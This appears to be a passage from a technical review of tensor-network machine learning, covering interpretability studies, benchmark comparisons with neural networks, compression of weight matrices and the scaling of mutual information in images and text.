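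The first dataset contains heartbeats from a patient with heart failure, each recorded as 140 values. Hohenfeld and colleagues computed the expected value and standard deviation at each point, then plotted a flagged heartbeat over them. The heartbeat left the normal range in several places, most clearly in a sharp rise and reversal at the end, which they identify as a sign of premature ventricular contraction, an arrhythmia. The tree learned narrower ranges than the chain, so the anomaly stood out more. This explanation is easy to understand, but it hardly needs a tensor network, because anyone can calculate the mean and standard deviation at each point directly from the training data.

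The second dataset contains satellite images of 3 × 3 pixels in four colour bands, or 36 inputs per image. Hohenfeld and colleagues used the trained chain and tree to compute the mutual information between every pair of inputs. Both models gave similar, regular patterns that matched the layout of pixels and bands. When the researchers estimated mutual information from the data alone, using histograms, the same pattern appeared less sharply in the regular samples and was absent from the mixed data used for training. They conclude that a trained model can help separate the structure of regular data from the anomalies.

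This is one of the better checks in the literature, because the histogram estimate doesn't use the model. Agreement was not guaranteed, since the two kinds of mutual information can differ, as in the parity example. But Hohenfeld and colleagues rescaled every set of values to run from 0 to 1 and compared the patterns by eye, so the check covers only which pairs are strongly related, not how strongly.

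The third dataset contains emails described by 57 features, most of them the frequencies of words and characters that help to identify spam. For a flagged email, Hohenfeld and colleagues fixed the features that looked normal and computed the expected values of the others. The model's main advantage is that it can compute these values even though hardly any other email matches on all the fixed features, which leaves too few emails to average over.

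The expected value of feature 57, given the rest of the email, was itself outside the feature's normal range. A value can therefore be unusual in general but expected in its context, and Hohenfeld and colleagues advise against relying on either measure alone. They leave it to domain experts to decide which deviations matter, but don't report asking any experts to use the explanations.

### What a chain learns from time series

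Moore, Stackhouse and colleagues (2025), in *Using matrix-product states for time-series machine learning*, trained a chain on the electricity demand of a small Italian city. The training set had 67 days, each recorded as 24 hourly values. They wanted to know which hours reveal most about the rest of the day. For each of 1,029 test days, they fixed the hours at their actual values one at a time, in order, and recomputed the on-site entropy of the remaining hours after each step. The average entropy fell most sharply after they fixed hours 1, 2, 8 and 18, which they conclude are crucial for determining the others.

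The entropies are exact properties of the model, but they don't fully support this conclusion. Hour 8 stands out when the previous seven hours are already fixed, and a different order could produce a different list. The average also covers only the hours not yet fixed, so fixing a very uncertain hour can lower it even if the other hours are as uncertain as before. A more direct test would check whether the model predicts the rest of the day better from hours 1, 2, 8 and 18 alone than from four other hours. Moore and colleagues do not report such a test.

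They also generated artificial days from the model and compared them with real ones. The artificial days had the two daily peaks and the dip between them, but they varied less than the real days, and very few began with high demand. They acknowledge that this comparison was visual.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly what a chain learns. They generated 1,000 noisy waves with the same period and upward trend, but only eight different starting points in the cycle. They trained a chain on these waves, then tested it on waves with 5,000 evenly spaced starting points. They hid half of the values in each test wave, and the chain had to fill them in.

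The chain's error was close to the minimum possible near the eight starting points in the training data and peaked midway between them, so it had not learned the general rule for such waves, which would have worked equally well everywhere. A simple method that copies the missing values from the most similar training example showed the same pattern, with larger errors. Moore and colleagues interpret the chain as a compressed version of this nearest-neighbour method. They expect that a chain with the same tensor at every position could learn all the starting points from just one of them.

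This experiment tested the model's behaviour without looking at any tensors, and the same test would work on any neural network that fills in missing values. It was more informative than the entropies for this question.

Ran and Su describe a construction that helps to explain the result. Take the feature tensor Φ of every training example and add them all up. This "lazy-learning" state needs no training, and with the cosine and sine feature map, its output for a new image x is proportional to a sum of similarities to the training images x′:

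cos(π(x₁ − x₁′)/2) · cos(π(x₂ − x₂′)/2) ⋯ cos(π(x_N − x_N′)/2)

The product shrinks quickly as images become less alike. If all 784 pixels differ by 0.1, it is only about 0.00006. The most similar training images therefore dominate the sum, much as in a nearest-neighbour method. Ran and Su treat a trained generative chain as an approximation of this state with a limited bond dimension. They report that, in image classification, the chain is less accurate than the exact sum on the training images but more accurate on the test images, so the compression reduces overfitting. Moore and colleagues used a different feature map, which gives different similarities, but their chain's behaviour fits this description.

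### Entropy as a measure of relevance

Ran and Su recommend selecting input features with high on-site entropy, arguing that an important feature is strongly entangled with the others.

In a model of unlabelled data, the on-site entropy measures how strongly an input depends on the other inputs, not how useful it is for a later task. Two inputs that are always equal both get the maximum entropy, although either could be removed without losing anything. An input that is independent of all the others gets zero, even if it determines the label. The measure can also fail in a classifier. With the feature map (1, x), the function f = x₁x₂ depends on both inputs, yet each has an on-site entropy of zero, the same as an input that the model ignores.

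The ranking may still be useful on real data, and we can test this by removing inputs. Felser and colleagues did so in *Quantum-inspired machine learning on high-energy physics data* (2021). They trained a tree to distinguish two kinds of particle jet using 16 measurements, then used the entropies and correlations in the trained tree to select eight of them. Using correlations as well as entropies helps with the problem of duplicates. A tree trained on the selected eight was nearly as accurate as the original, while one trained on the eight lowest-ranked measurements did much worse. This is good evidence that the ranking worked for that dataset, but failures like x₁x₂ could still occur elsewhere.

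Comparing the ranking with exact SHAP values would be another check. Exact values have no sampling error, so any disagreement would come from the measures themselves. Neither Moore and colleagues nor Hohenfeld and colleagues make this comparison.

### The argument for built-in interpretability

Ran and Su define interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. They argue that probabilistic models meet this standard because people can follow statistical reasoning. Their examples are Bayesian networks, which represent variables and their dependencies as a graph, and Boltzmann machines. Both are much less accurate than deep neural networks. In their view, tensor networks could combine the interpretability of probabilistic models with the accuracy of deep neural networks, since Born's rule gives tensor networks a probabilistic meaning too. Physicists can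 also apply decades of theory about entanglement to tensor networks.

One difficulty with this argument is that having a probabilistic meaning does not by itself make the parts of a model understandable. A Bayesian network is usually readable because people choose its variables, such as "smokes" and "has lung cancer", and can check each dependence against what they know. The hidden units of a Boltzmann machine have no such names, and one generally cannot compute its normalising constant exactly. If Boltzmann machines count as "white-box" models, the term covers models that are neither readable nor tractable.

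The argument is stronger for questions about missing information. Suppose a system flags an event. Any model can show whether it would still do so for a different user by running again with that input changed. But finding its output when the user is unknown requires averaging over every possible user, weighted by probability. With several unknown inputs, the number of combinations grows exponentially. A chain or tree tensor network can still compute the average exactly, while an ordinary neural network classifier usually needs a filler value or random samples. This is an advantage for explaining decisions, even if nobody reads the individual tensors.

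### Reading the bonds

Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, go further, claiming that the bonds themselves carry meaningful features. (Orús also co-wrote the cybersecurity study, and both papers come largely from Multiverse Computing, which develops tensor-network software.) They consider neural networks in which a chain of tensors replaces a large weight matrix. A chain of four tensors is equivalent to a stack of four sparse linear layers, each applying one tensor and leaving the other indices unchanged. The bonds connect these layers much as hidden units connect the layers of an ordinary network, so they may show how features develop within what used to be a single matrix multiplication.

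Hamreras and colleagues also suggest using such chains inside sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's activations into simpler features. The bonds might then show how the autoencoder separates features that were mixed together. They propose these ideas for future research and do not inspect a trained model.

In a Born machine, one can look at the bonds more directly. Cut a chain or a tree at one bond and write Ψ in canonical form, with the singular directions as the basis. If p(α) are the squared singular values, scaled to add up to one, then the probability of the inputs on the left of the cut is

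p(left) = Σ p(α) · |u(α, left)|²

where u(α, left) is the singular vector for the bond value α. Each |u(α, left)|² is a probability distribution of its own, so the model is a mixture of χ simpler ones. We can draw samples from each of them to see what its bond value stands for. In a chain that generates digits row by row, each value of the middle bond would correspond to a collection of top halves, and a person could look for what they have in common.

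The odd-parity chain shows how this can succeed or fail. In the original basis, one bond value produces only beginnings with an even number of ones and the other only beginnings with an odd number, which a few samples would be enough to show. In the Hadamard basis, both values produce every beginning with equal probability, so the samples would reveal nothing. The model is the same in both bases, and canonical form allows either.

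Hamreras and colleagues acknowledge that changing the basis of a bond multiplies its features by a matrix, but they do not say how to choose a basis in which the features are meaningful. An ordinary neural network with ReLU has less of this freedom, because ReLU acts on each unit separately and rotating the units would change the network's output. This gives a reason to inspect individual units, though it doesn't guarantee that they are readable. There is no similar reason to inspect the individual values of a bond unless the singular values single out a basis.

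There are two good replies to this objection. First, a change of basis doesn't affect probabilities, entropies or mutual information. Second, one can look for information in the whole bond vector instead of its separate values. A linear probe, a linear model trained to predict some property from an internal vector, can absorb the change of basis. If a bond contains the running parity, a probe can recover it in the original basis, the Hadamard basis or any other, but someone still has to guess the property in advance.

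Large bonds are a separate problem. The chains in the cybersecurity and electricity studies had maximum bond dimensions of about 120 and 80, respectively, and the bonds at the top of Stoudenmire's digit classifiers reached dimensions of several hundred. Bonds of this size carry as many internal features as a moderately wide hidden layer, and each feature may depend on many inputs at once.

The singular values show how many directions the model uses substantially. A rough measure of this number is eˢ, where S is the entropy of the bond. If a bond of dimension 80 has an entropy of 1.4, it behaves roughly as though it had four equally important directions, and a person could begin by inspecting the few with the largest singular values. The rest may still matter for telling similar classes apart.

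Avoiding the bonds doesn't solve the problem of size either. An analyst could inspect the mutual information between all 253 pairs of 23 features in a single picture, but the 784 pixels of an MNIST image form 306,936 pairs. A computer can calculate all of them, but a person would need some way to choose which to look at. Inspecting pairs can also miss patterns, such as parity, that involve many inputs together.

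### The order of the inputs

What an inspection finds also depends on the input order, which the network's builder chooses. Suppose the data consist of four bits, where bits 1 and 2 are always equal, bits 3 and 4 are always equal, and the two pairs are independent. In a chain with positive amplitudes and the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the middle bond has zero entropy and needs only one value, so the two halves look unrelated. If the same bits are arranged in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the middle bond has an entropy of 1.39 and needs four values, so the halves look strongly related.

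On-site entropies and pairwise mutual information do not change in this example, because their definitions do not involve an input's position in the chain. In practice the order can affect them indirectly, because a chain with a limited bond dimension and a poor order may be unable to represent the data accurately and will then learn different probabilities.

This objection is less serious for the electricity study because time series have a natural order, unlike the pixels of an image or the fields of a computer log.

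One reply is to train networks of different shapes and trust only the findings they share. The satellite study is a small example, because a chain and a tree gave similar patterns of mutual information. Another reply is to learn the shape from the data, as the adaptive trees in *Plastic tensor networks for interpretable generative modeling* do. The learned shape can then be inspected too, though it may be sensitive to small changes in the data.

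### Does a tree learn a readable hierarchy?

The layers of a tree or a MERA seem the most promising place to look for readable components, since each has a known scale. The lower layers might represent edges, the layers above them strokes, and those near the top parts of digits. Researchers had reported such a hierarchy in deep neural networks, but in 2018 Stoudenmire left open whether his trees learn one. He suggested grouping pixels in two dimensions and replacing the tree with a MERA, and either change might make the layers easier to interpret.

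There is little sign that anyone has answered this question. In their critical 2026 review, Valverde and colleagues describe trees and MERA as designed to extract features in a structured and traceable way, but they cite Stoudenmire's 2018 paper for this. They would probably have cited a later demonstration if a well-known one existed. Hohenfeld and colleagues trained trees in 2025 that provided information about inputs and pairs of inputs, but they did not examine what the intermediate layers represent. Reyes and Stoudenmire still give the clearest account of what a MERA's layers compute, but they fixed those layers as wavelets before training.

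For chains, *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States* gives at least a small example, in which a tensor sorts the beginnings of strings by parity. But the researchers knew the rule that generated the strings, so they knew what to look for. In a tree trained on photographs, someone would first have to find candidate meanings, perhaps by sampling from the mixture at each bond, and then test each one by editing the images.

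## How well do tensor networks perform against ordinary neural networks?

On small image datasets, models built entirely from tensor networks usually score a few percentage points below convolutional networks. The gap looks much wider on colour photographs, and there is no gap on some small scientific datasets. These estimates are all rough because few studies compare models of the same size. Ordinary neural networks that store their weight matrices as tensor networks often perform very well, but their performance is weak evidence about models built entirely from tensor networks.

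### Clothing pictures

Chains and trees classify 98 to 99 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, so the harder Fashion-MNIST dataset gives a better comparison. In *Geometric Prototype Learning in Quantum Hilbert Space with Matrix Product States*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a separate chain, used as a Born machine, for each of the ten kinds of clothing. They assigned each new image to the class whose chain gave it the highest probability. The chains classified 84.8 per cent of the test images correctly on average, compared with 87.7 per cent for a fully connected network and 90.4 per cent for a convolutional one. Their accuracy also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points against about 0.5 for the two neural networks. The paper gives no model sizes, so the chains may have been larger or smaller than the neural networks.

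A linear classifier typically reaches about 85.2 per cent on the same dataset, according to *Experimental Investigation of Time Series Classification using a Self-Pulsing Microring Resonator Network* (2025). The chains therefore did no better on average than a model with no interactions between pixels, partly because each chain learns what one class looks like rather than how the classes differ.

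Tensor networks trained directly to classify have done better. Žunkovič (2022), in *Deep tensor networks with matrix product operators*, reported an error rate of 8.3 per cent (91.7 per cent accuracy) for a deep network whose enormous weight matrices are tensor networks called matrix product operators. A matrix product operator is a chain of tensors, each with an input index and an output index, so the whole chain represents a matrix. Hsing and Tu (2026), in *Tensor-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached 93.7 per cent accuracy with a hybrid of tensors and a convolutional network.

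| Model | Source | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain per class | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 84.8% |
| Tree with a chain on top | Stoudenmire, 2018 | 89.0% |
| Tree with limited CP rank and dropout | Chen and Barthel, 2023 | 90.3% |
| Deep tensor network | Žunkovič, 2022 | 91.7% |
| Fully connected network | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 87.7% |
| Convolutional network | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 90.4% |
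| Convolutional network with one convolution layer | Hsing and Tu, 2026 | 92.5% |
| Hybrid with two tensor layers | Hsing and Tu, 2026 | 93.7% |

The three best results for pure tensor networks date from before 2025, so they don't show what current methods can do. The best of them beats one of the two convolutional networks and loses to the other, so whether tensor networks come out ahead depends on the baseline.

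The hybrid replaces each nine-weight 3 × 3 filter of a convolutional network with a full tensor over the nine pixels, which has 2⁹ = 512 weights. With one layer, it beat an ordinary convolutional network at every number of filters that Hsing and Tu tried. But each of the hybrid's filters has 57 times as many weights, so the two networks were not the same size. Hsing and Tu also reported the best test accuracy from each training run, which slightly inflates every score. The two-layer version applies a sigmoid, a nonlinear function, between its layers, so it is not a tensor network.

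The list has no entry for a two-dimensional grid of tensors. Valverde and colleagues report that one such model, from 2021, matched feed-forward neural networks while using significantly fewer parameters, and beat tree tensor networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. This is the most favourable comparison that accounts for model size, though convolutional networks would have been stronger competitors. The list also has no entry for MERA. The nearest substitute is the MERA that Kong and colleagues trained on MNIST, which scored eight points below a convolutional network.

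### Photographs, heartbeats and text

Accuracy falls sharply on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. *Typical Machine Learning Datasets as Low-Depth Quantum Circuits* (2025) compared chains and matrix product operators with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that is not a neural network. The support vector machine reached 56.7 per cent when given each image as sixteen patches. It overfitted badly, with a training accuracy of 95.6 per cent, but still beat the matrix product operator. The convolutional network that Hallam and colleagues compressed in 2017 reached 88.9 per cent on the same dataset.

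Other researchers have also used photographs. *(MPO)$^2$* (2026) trained polynomial models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, building them from matrix product operators, but had to replace its faster-converging Newton method with gradient descent because the inputs were too large. Nie's tree-shaped networks handle larger images, but they are no longer tensor networks when they use layer normalisation. Comparisons on photographs between pure tensor networks and neural networks of the same size are hard to find.

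Chains have done best on small datasets. Zhang and colleagues also used their method to locate the origin of premature heartbeats from 12-channel electrocardiograms. They trained one chain per channel for each of five locations in the heart. The chains classified 91.7 per cent of the test samples correctly, compared with 89.0 per cent for a convolutional network. When the models classified the side of the heart first and then the exact location, the chains scored 93.3 per cent and the convolutional network 89.2 per cent.

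Each run tested only about 90 samples, so the lead of 2.7 points amounts to two or three of them. A bigger problem is how Zhang and colleagues divided the data. They cut 86 recordings into 491 samples of two heartbeats each, and describe splitting the samples randomly into training and test sets. If the split ignored which recording a sample came from, most test samples had near-copies in the training set. That would favour any method that relies on similarity between samples, and earlier experiments suggest that generative chains behave like a compressed nearest-neighbour method. Repeating the test with the data split by patient would show whether the lead remains.

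For tables of mixed features, the closest result is the chain that Aizpurua and colleagues trained on computer logs, which they say rivals autoencoders at detecting attacks. Comparable results for language modelling are also hard to find. Most tensor-network work on text compresses parts of a neural network, and language models with bilinear layers are a different design. Valverde and colleagues think these architectures haven't been benchmarked enough against leading vision and language models to say how competitive they are.

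### A controlled comparison on collider data

*Classical versus Quantum* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2022) compares tensor networks with quantum circuits rather than neural networks, but it varies the size of the tensor networks systematically, which helps in finding causes. The task was to distinguish jets produced by top quarks from ordinary jets, using images of the energy the jets leave in a detector. Araz and Spannowsky report that a chain matched the best convolutional networks at this task in their earlier work. To fit the quantum hardware, they shrank each image to 4 × 4 pixels and used the central four, then six, then all 16.

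They trained a chain, a tree and a MERA, and a quantum circuit of the same shape as each. With four pixels, the two kinds of model performed about equally well. With six, the AUC depended on both the bond dimension χ and the length d of each pixel's feature vector:

| d | χ | Chain | Tree | MERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.811 | 0.755 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.819 | 0.803 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.818 | 0.849 | 0.848 |
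| 5 | 10 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.901 |
| Quantum circuit | – | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.914 |

Larger bond dimensions barely changed the performance of the chain and the MERA, while longer feature vectors improved all three networks. The quantum circuits had at most 17 parameters, and the tensor networks that matched or approached their performance had thousands. Araz and Spannowsky conclude that tensor networks need exponentially large bond dimensions to capture what the circuits capture.

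The table does not support that conclusion. With six pixels, d = 2 and two classes, the full weight tensor has only 2⁶ × 2 = 128 entries, and a chain or tree with a bond dimension of 8 can represent any such tensor exactly. The chains and trees in the second and third rows can therefore all compute the same functions. Their scores range from 0.803 to 0.849, so the differences must come from training or from chance, which we can't rule out with only one score for each model.

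Longer feature vectors also help because they give a classical network the terms that a quantum circuit's output depends on. That output is an expectation value, which contains each pixel's vector twice, so it depends on cos², sin² and cos·sin of the pixel's angle. Up to constants, these are the components of the classical feature map with d = 3. A classical chain with d = 3 and a bond dimension of only 4 can reproduce any of the chain-shaped circuits exactly, for any number of pixels, if both scale the pixels in the same way. The printed formulas scale them differently. In the classical version, pixel values of 0 and 2 have the same effect on the squared output, although the values run from 0 to π, and this may have reduced the tensor networks' performance.

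So the classical networks did not lack capacity, and the circuits may just have been easier to train. The circuits had very few parameters, and Araz and Spannowsky trained them with a different algorithm and a learning rate 100 times as high. With all 16 pixels, the circuits outperformed the tensor networks even though they were trained on 10,000 images and the tensor networks on 50,000.

### What holds tensor networks back

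Tensors grow quickly with bond dimension. Doubling the bond dimension multiplies the size of a tensor by four in a chain, by eight in a binary tree, and by 16 in a disentangler or a two-dimensional grid, where a tensor has four bonds. For 16 pixels with d = 10 and χ = 20, the collider chain had 56,600 parameters and the MERA had 10.2 million. It is less clear how much of the accuracy gap this growth explains. Larger bonds greatly reduced the error of Stoudenmire and Schwab's model on MNIST, but the collider chain stopped improving almost at once as the bond dimension increased.

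Flattening an image into a line also measurably lowers performance, as Cheng and colleagues found with their generative trees. Araz and Spannowsky tested the effect on 6 × 6 jet images. A tree that first merged square blocks of four pixels scored 7 per cent higher than a chain that followed an S-shaped path, with nearly the same number of parameters (1,645 and 1,730). With d = 10 and χ = 20, however, the tree had 1.9 million parameters to the chain's 136,600 and scored 3 per cent lower, which Araz and Spannowsky attribute to the difficulty of training it. Flattening therefore explains part of the gap, but a network with a better layout can still score lower if it is hard to train.

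Training can fail because the output is a product of many tensors. If each of 784 factors is 10 per cent too large, the product is about 10³² times too large, and if each is 10 per cent too small, the product almost vanishes. Novikov and colleagues got training to work by starting from a linear model. Canonical form also keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking too much during sweeping, and Valverde and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that gradients do not vanish exponentially in networks made of isometries.

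Araz and Spannowsky looked for another sign of difficult training, a flat loss landscape, in which changing most of the parameters barely affects the output. They found that the landscape was flat and became flatter as the bonds grew. Some of this flatness is harmless, however, because it comes from redundant parameters, which do not by themselves prevent training from finding a good solution along other directions. Their six-pixel chain with d = 2 and χ = 10 has 860 parameters but only 128 independent weights, so at least 732 directions in parameter space must be completely flat. Gauge freedom causes much of this redundancy.

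The evidence on overfitting is mixed. Chen and Barthel's trees overfitted as their bonds grew. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025), a tensor network that classified land cover recognised about 90 per cent of the vineyards in its training data but only about half of those in the test data. Araz and Spannowsky, who had 1.2 million training images, saw no overfitting. On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary networks overfitted nearly as much as tensor networks. The accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' chains dropped by 10.8 points between training and test images, compared with 10.5 for the fully connected network and 9.1 for the convolutional one.

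The fixed feature map has the clearest experimental support as a cause of the performance gap. At χ = 10, increasing the feature vector's length from d = 2 to d = 5 raised the AUC of the collider networks by 0.06 to 0.08. But longer feature vectors can lead to overfitting, as in Stoudenmire and Schwab's toy model. A neural network avoids this trade-off by learning its own features layer by layer.

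*When AI meets quantum information* suggests that tensor networks may be fundamentally limited in what they can learn because they lack nonlinear functions between their layers. Valverde and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical limit. They attribute the performance gap to the field's history, in which physicists and mathematicians cared more about theory than about usable software and realistic tests. Neither review tests its explanation. The hybrid by Hsing and Tu does not settle the matter, because it adds a nonlinear function while also sharing weights across the image and processing it in small patches. A direct test would require training the same deep tensor network with and without the nonlinear functions and changing nothing else.

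Hsing and Tu conjecture instead that tensor networks suit the long-range correlations of quantum systems, while pictures consist mostly of local patterns. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation by Cheng and colleagues that chain-shaped networks do badly on natural images because correlations in these networks decay too quickly with distance. Each explanation may be right about a different shape of network.

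Hardware is a more practical obstacle. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large matrices, but a tensor network often needs many small contractions, which slows training. Slow training keeps models and experiments small, but it does not make a trained model less accurate. It can therefore explain the lack of large tests better than it explains the scores on Fashion-MNIST.

### Compressed neural networks

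In their 2025 position paper, Hamreras and colleagues call neural networks with compressed weight matrices "tensorized neural networks" (TNNs). Valverde and colleagues use the same abbreviation for models made entirely of tensor networks, so a claim about "TNNs" can refer to either kind.

To compress a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, one can split its row index into five indices of four values each, do the same with its column index, and write the result as a chain of five tensors. With a bond dimension of 16, the chain has 12,800 numbers instead of 1,048,576. This differs from ordinary low-rank compression. The identity matrix has full rank, so low-rank matrices approximate it poorly, but a chain with a bond dimension of 1 represents it exactly. A low-rank matrix, in turn, may need a large bond dimension.

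Compression often works well. Valverde and colleagues describe a model for judging film reviews whose embedding layer, the table that turns words into vectors, shrank by a factor of 441 while accuracy rose by one percentage point. In a translation model, shrinking the embedding layer 15-fold lowered BLEU, a standard score for translations, by only 0.3 points.

These results show that the original layers were redundant, but not that a tensor network could do the whole task. In the experiment by Hallam and colleagues, a narrow pair of ordinary layers also kept most of the CIFAR-10 accuracy, because that accuracy came mostly from the convolutional layers. Compressed networks also keep their nonlinear functions, so they generally don't allow the exact calculations that chains and trees do.

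Hamreras and colleagues argue that tensorized networks deserve more attention, and they name four barriers to using them at scale:

- Current hardware and software are built for dense matrices, so fewer parameters need not mean faster computation. Rebuilding the full matrix before applying it is always slower than using the original layer. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* proposes a measure of this gap between theoretical savings and actual speed.
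- Nobody knows well which tasks suit these networks. Compression after training fails if the trained weights lack the required structure, and training a compressed network from scratch remains little explored.
- Designers have to choose the shape of each tensor network, the number of tensors and every bond dimension, mostly by trial and error.
- Tensor networks do not combine easily with quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. Most quantization methods assume dense matrices.

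The nonlinear functions also cause difficulty because they act on each number of a layer's output separately, so the network has to turn a compressed output back into a full array before applying them. Hamreras and colleagues would like to keep the data compressed throughout by applying nonlinear functions to the small tensors, though they warn that using ReLU this way could delete useful negative values. Valverde and colleagues say that representing nonlinear functions as tensors is probably the most important open technical problem for wider adoption. Even a good solution would help only if the data compress well, and Hamreras and colleagues say it is an open question whether text, images and audio do.

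## Do images and text have the structure that these networks assume?

A tensor network with small bonds can only represent weight tensors in which certain groups of inputs are weakly linked, and the network's shape determines which groups. Measurements suggest that a two-dimensional grid can come fairly close to representing images, while chains and trees are probably both poorly suited to long texts. These measurements are uncertain, though, and a classifier may work with much weaker links between inputs than they suggest. In one experiment, models with no entanglement between distant pixels still classified most images correctly.

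### Entropy across a cut

To find the largest possible entropy between a group of inputs and the rest, we count the bonds that have to be cut to separate them. Cutting n bonds of dimension χ leaves χⁿ combinations of values, so the entropy is at most n·ln χ, as Convy, Huggins and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning*. With χ fixed, only the number of bonds matters:

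| Network | Group of inputs | Bonds to cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | L neighbours in a row | 2 |
| Binary tree | L neighbours in a row | 1 if they form a complete branch, otherwise up to about 2·log₂L |
| MERA | L neighbours in a row | proportional to log L |
| Two-dimensional grid | a square of L × L | 4L |

A chain therefore suits data in which a long stretch depends on its surroundings no more strongly than a short one does. Trees and MERA allow this dependence to grow with the logarithm of the stretch's length. A grid allows it to grow with the perimeter of a region, which is the area law in two dimensions. Random tensors typically follow a volume law, in which the dependence grows with the number of inputs in the region. None of these networks can follow a volume law unless the bond dimension grows exponentially.

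When a chain runs through an MNIST image row by row, separating the top half from the bottom half cuts only one bond, although 28 pairs of pixels touch across the boundary. Separating a central square of side L cuts 2L bonds, because the chain enters and leaves the square once in each of its L rows. The horizontal cut is therefore a much harder test for a chain.

### Why correlations in a chain decay exponentially

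A related limit applies to two single inputs that are far apart. Suppose a chain models the probabilities of a long sequence, with the same tensor at every position. To get the joint probability of two symbols a and b at distance τ, we sum over the symbols between them, and each position contributes the same transfer matrix T. In a hidden Markov model, T holds the probabilities of moving between hidden states. In a Born machine, it is the χ² × χ² matrix that performs one step in calculating Z.

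Scale T so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, and let λ₂ be the next largest. Multiplying T by itself τ times raises every eigenvalue to the power τ, so

P(a,b) = P(a)·P(b) + λ₂^τ · D(a,b) + smaller terms

where D does not depend on the distance. The eigenvalue 1 produces the term P(a)·P(b) because its part of the matrix splits into a left factor and a right factor. The other terms shrink exponentially. Mutual information is zero for independent symbols and grows with the square of a small departure from independence, so it falls as λ₂^(2τ). Lin and Tegmark (2016) prove this for Markov chains and hidden Markov models in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, and the same algebra works for Born machines.

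Take a sequence of bits in which each bit equals the previous one with probability 0.9. The transfer matrix is [0.9 0.1; 0.1 0.9], with eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, and two bits at distance τ are equal with probability ½(1 + 0.8^τ). Their mutual information is 0.37 nats for neighbours (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), 0.0058 at distance 10 and 0.00007 at distance 20. (Lin and Tegmark work with a simpler quantity, which here is exactly 0.8^(2τ). They say that it approaches the mutual information when the dependence is weak, but it is then twice as large. The rate of decay is the same.)

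If several eigenvalues have size 1, however, the mutual information can settle at a constant. For example, a chain with a bond dimension of 2 can make all the bits in a sequence equal. Lin and Tegmark show that a Markov process can behave this way but can never produce a power law. A chain with a large bond dimension can still approximate a power law over a limited range by adding up exponentials with different decay rates.

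Chains trained on images usually have a different tensor at each position, so they have no single λ₂. With a bond dimension of only 2, such a chain can make the first and last pixels equal and all the others independent. But it can carry only a few such dependences at once.

### Power laws in trees and MERA

Lin and Tegmark also apply the 0.9 rule to a binary tree, in which each node has the same value as its parent with probability 0.9 and the bottom layer is the sequence. Two symbols at distance τ typically have a common ancestor about log₂τ layers up, so the path between them through the tree has about 2·log₂τ steps. The mutual information still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but the number of steps grows only logarithmically with distance, so the mutual information falls as a power law in distance, here roughly τ^(−1.29).

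| Distance | Steps in the chain | Mutual information, chain | Steps in the tree | Mutual information, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.086 | 4 | 0.086 |
| 32 | 32 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 0.0058 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁹ | 20 | 0.00007 |

Correlations in a tree follow a power law only on average over positions, because of its block boundaries. A MERA has a short path between any two nearby sites, so it suits critical systems such as Vidal's Ising chain, where correlations follow a power law everywhere.

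### Mutual information in data and entanglement in weights

Mutual information in the data and the entanglement entropy of a trained model's weight tensor are linked only under certain conditions, though people often treat a measurement of one as a measurement of the other.

Convy and colleagues prove such a link for a tensor whose squared entries are the probabilities of the inputs, as in a Born machine. They also require orthonormal features, which one can get by binning each input's values and giving every bin its own basis vector. The entanglement entropy across any cut is then at least the mutual information across it. If two halves of the data share 5 nats, for example, a chain needs a bond dimension of at least e⁵, or about 148, to model them exactly. For overlapping features, such as the cosine and sine pair, Convy and colleagues offer the bound only as a rule of thumb.

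No such bound holds for a classifier that only has to get the labels right. If every image is either all black or all white, the two halves share ln 2 of mutual information, but one pixel is enough to tell the images apart, so a weight tensor with zero entropy can classify them. If the inputs are instead eight independent random bits, and the label indicates whether the first four match the last four, the mutual information between the halves is zero. But with the feature map (1 − x, x), the tensor that outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise is a 16 × 16 identity matrix, which has the highest possible entropy, 4 ln 2, or about 2.8.

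### Measurements on text

Lin and Tegmark measured the mutual information between two symbols separated by different distances. Their data were 100 MB of English Wikipedia, 114 MB of French text, 27 MB of articles from the magazine Slate, about 178 million base pairs of human chromosome 5, and 5,727 notes from a Bach partita, with each note reduced to one of the twelve half-tones. Entropy estimates from raw frequency counts tend to be too low, so they used a corrected estimator and plotted error bands of one standard deviation.

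In every dataset, the mutual information fell roughly as a power law, a judgment based on the plotted curves. Some of the long-range dependence in the text has mundane sources, which seem to be mostly poems in the French sample and HTML-like markup in Wikipedia. But the decay is much slower than the exponential decay of a small Markov model, which is good evidence against a small chain with the same tensor at every position.

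It is weaker evidence for a tree. In *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021) measured the dependence between whole passages instead of single symbols. They took sequences of 50, 100 and 200 words from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles of about two million tokens, and represented each word by a vector of 50 numbers that reflects its typical contexts. They cut each sequence in two and estimated the mutual information between the parts with a neural network and with a nearest-neighbour method. The two methods gave almost identical results.

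For short left-hand parts, the mutual information grew as L^0.82, with a fitting uncertainty of 0.02 in the exponent. This is close to a volume law and much faster than the logarithmic growth that Lin and Tegmark's tree would produce. The two sets of measurements are compatible. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which every position has one perfectly correlated partner, chosen with a probability that falls with distance d as d^(−α). Correlations then decay as a power law, while the mutual information between a block of length L and the rest grows as L^(2−α). Setting α to about 1.18 reproduces the measured exponent, while α = 2 gives logarithmic growth.

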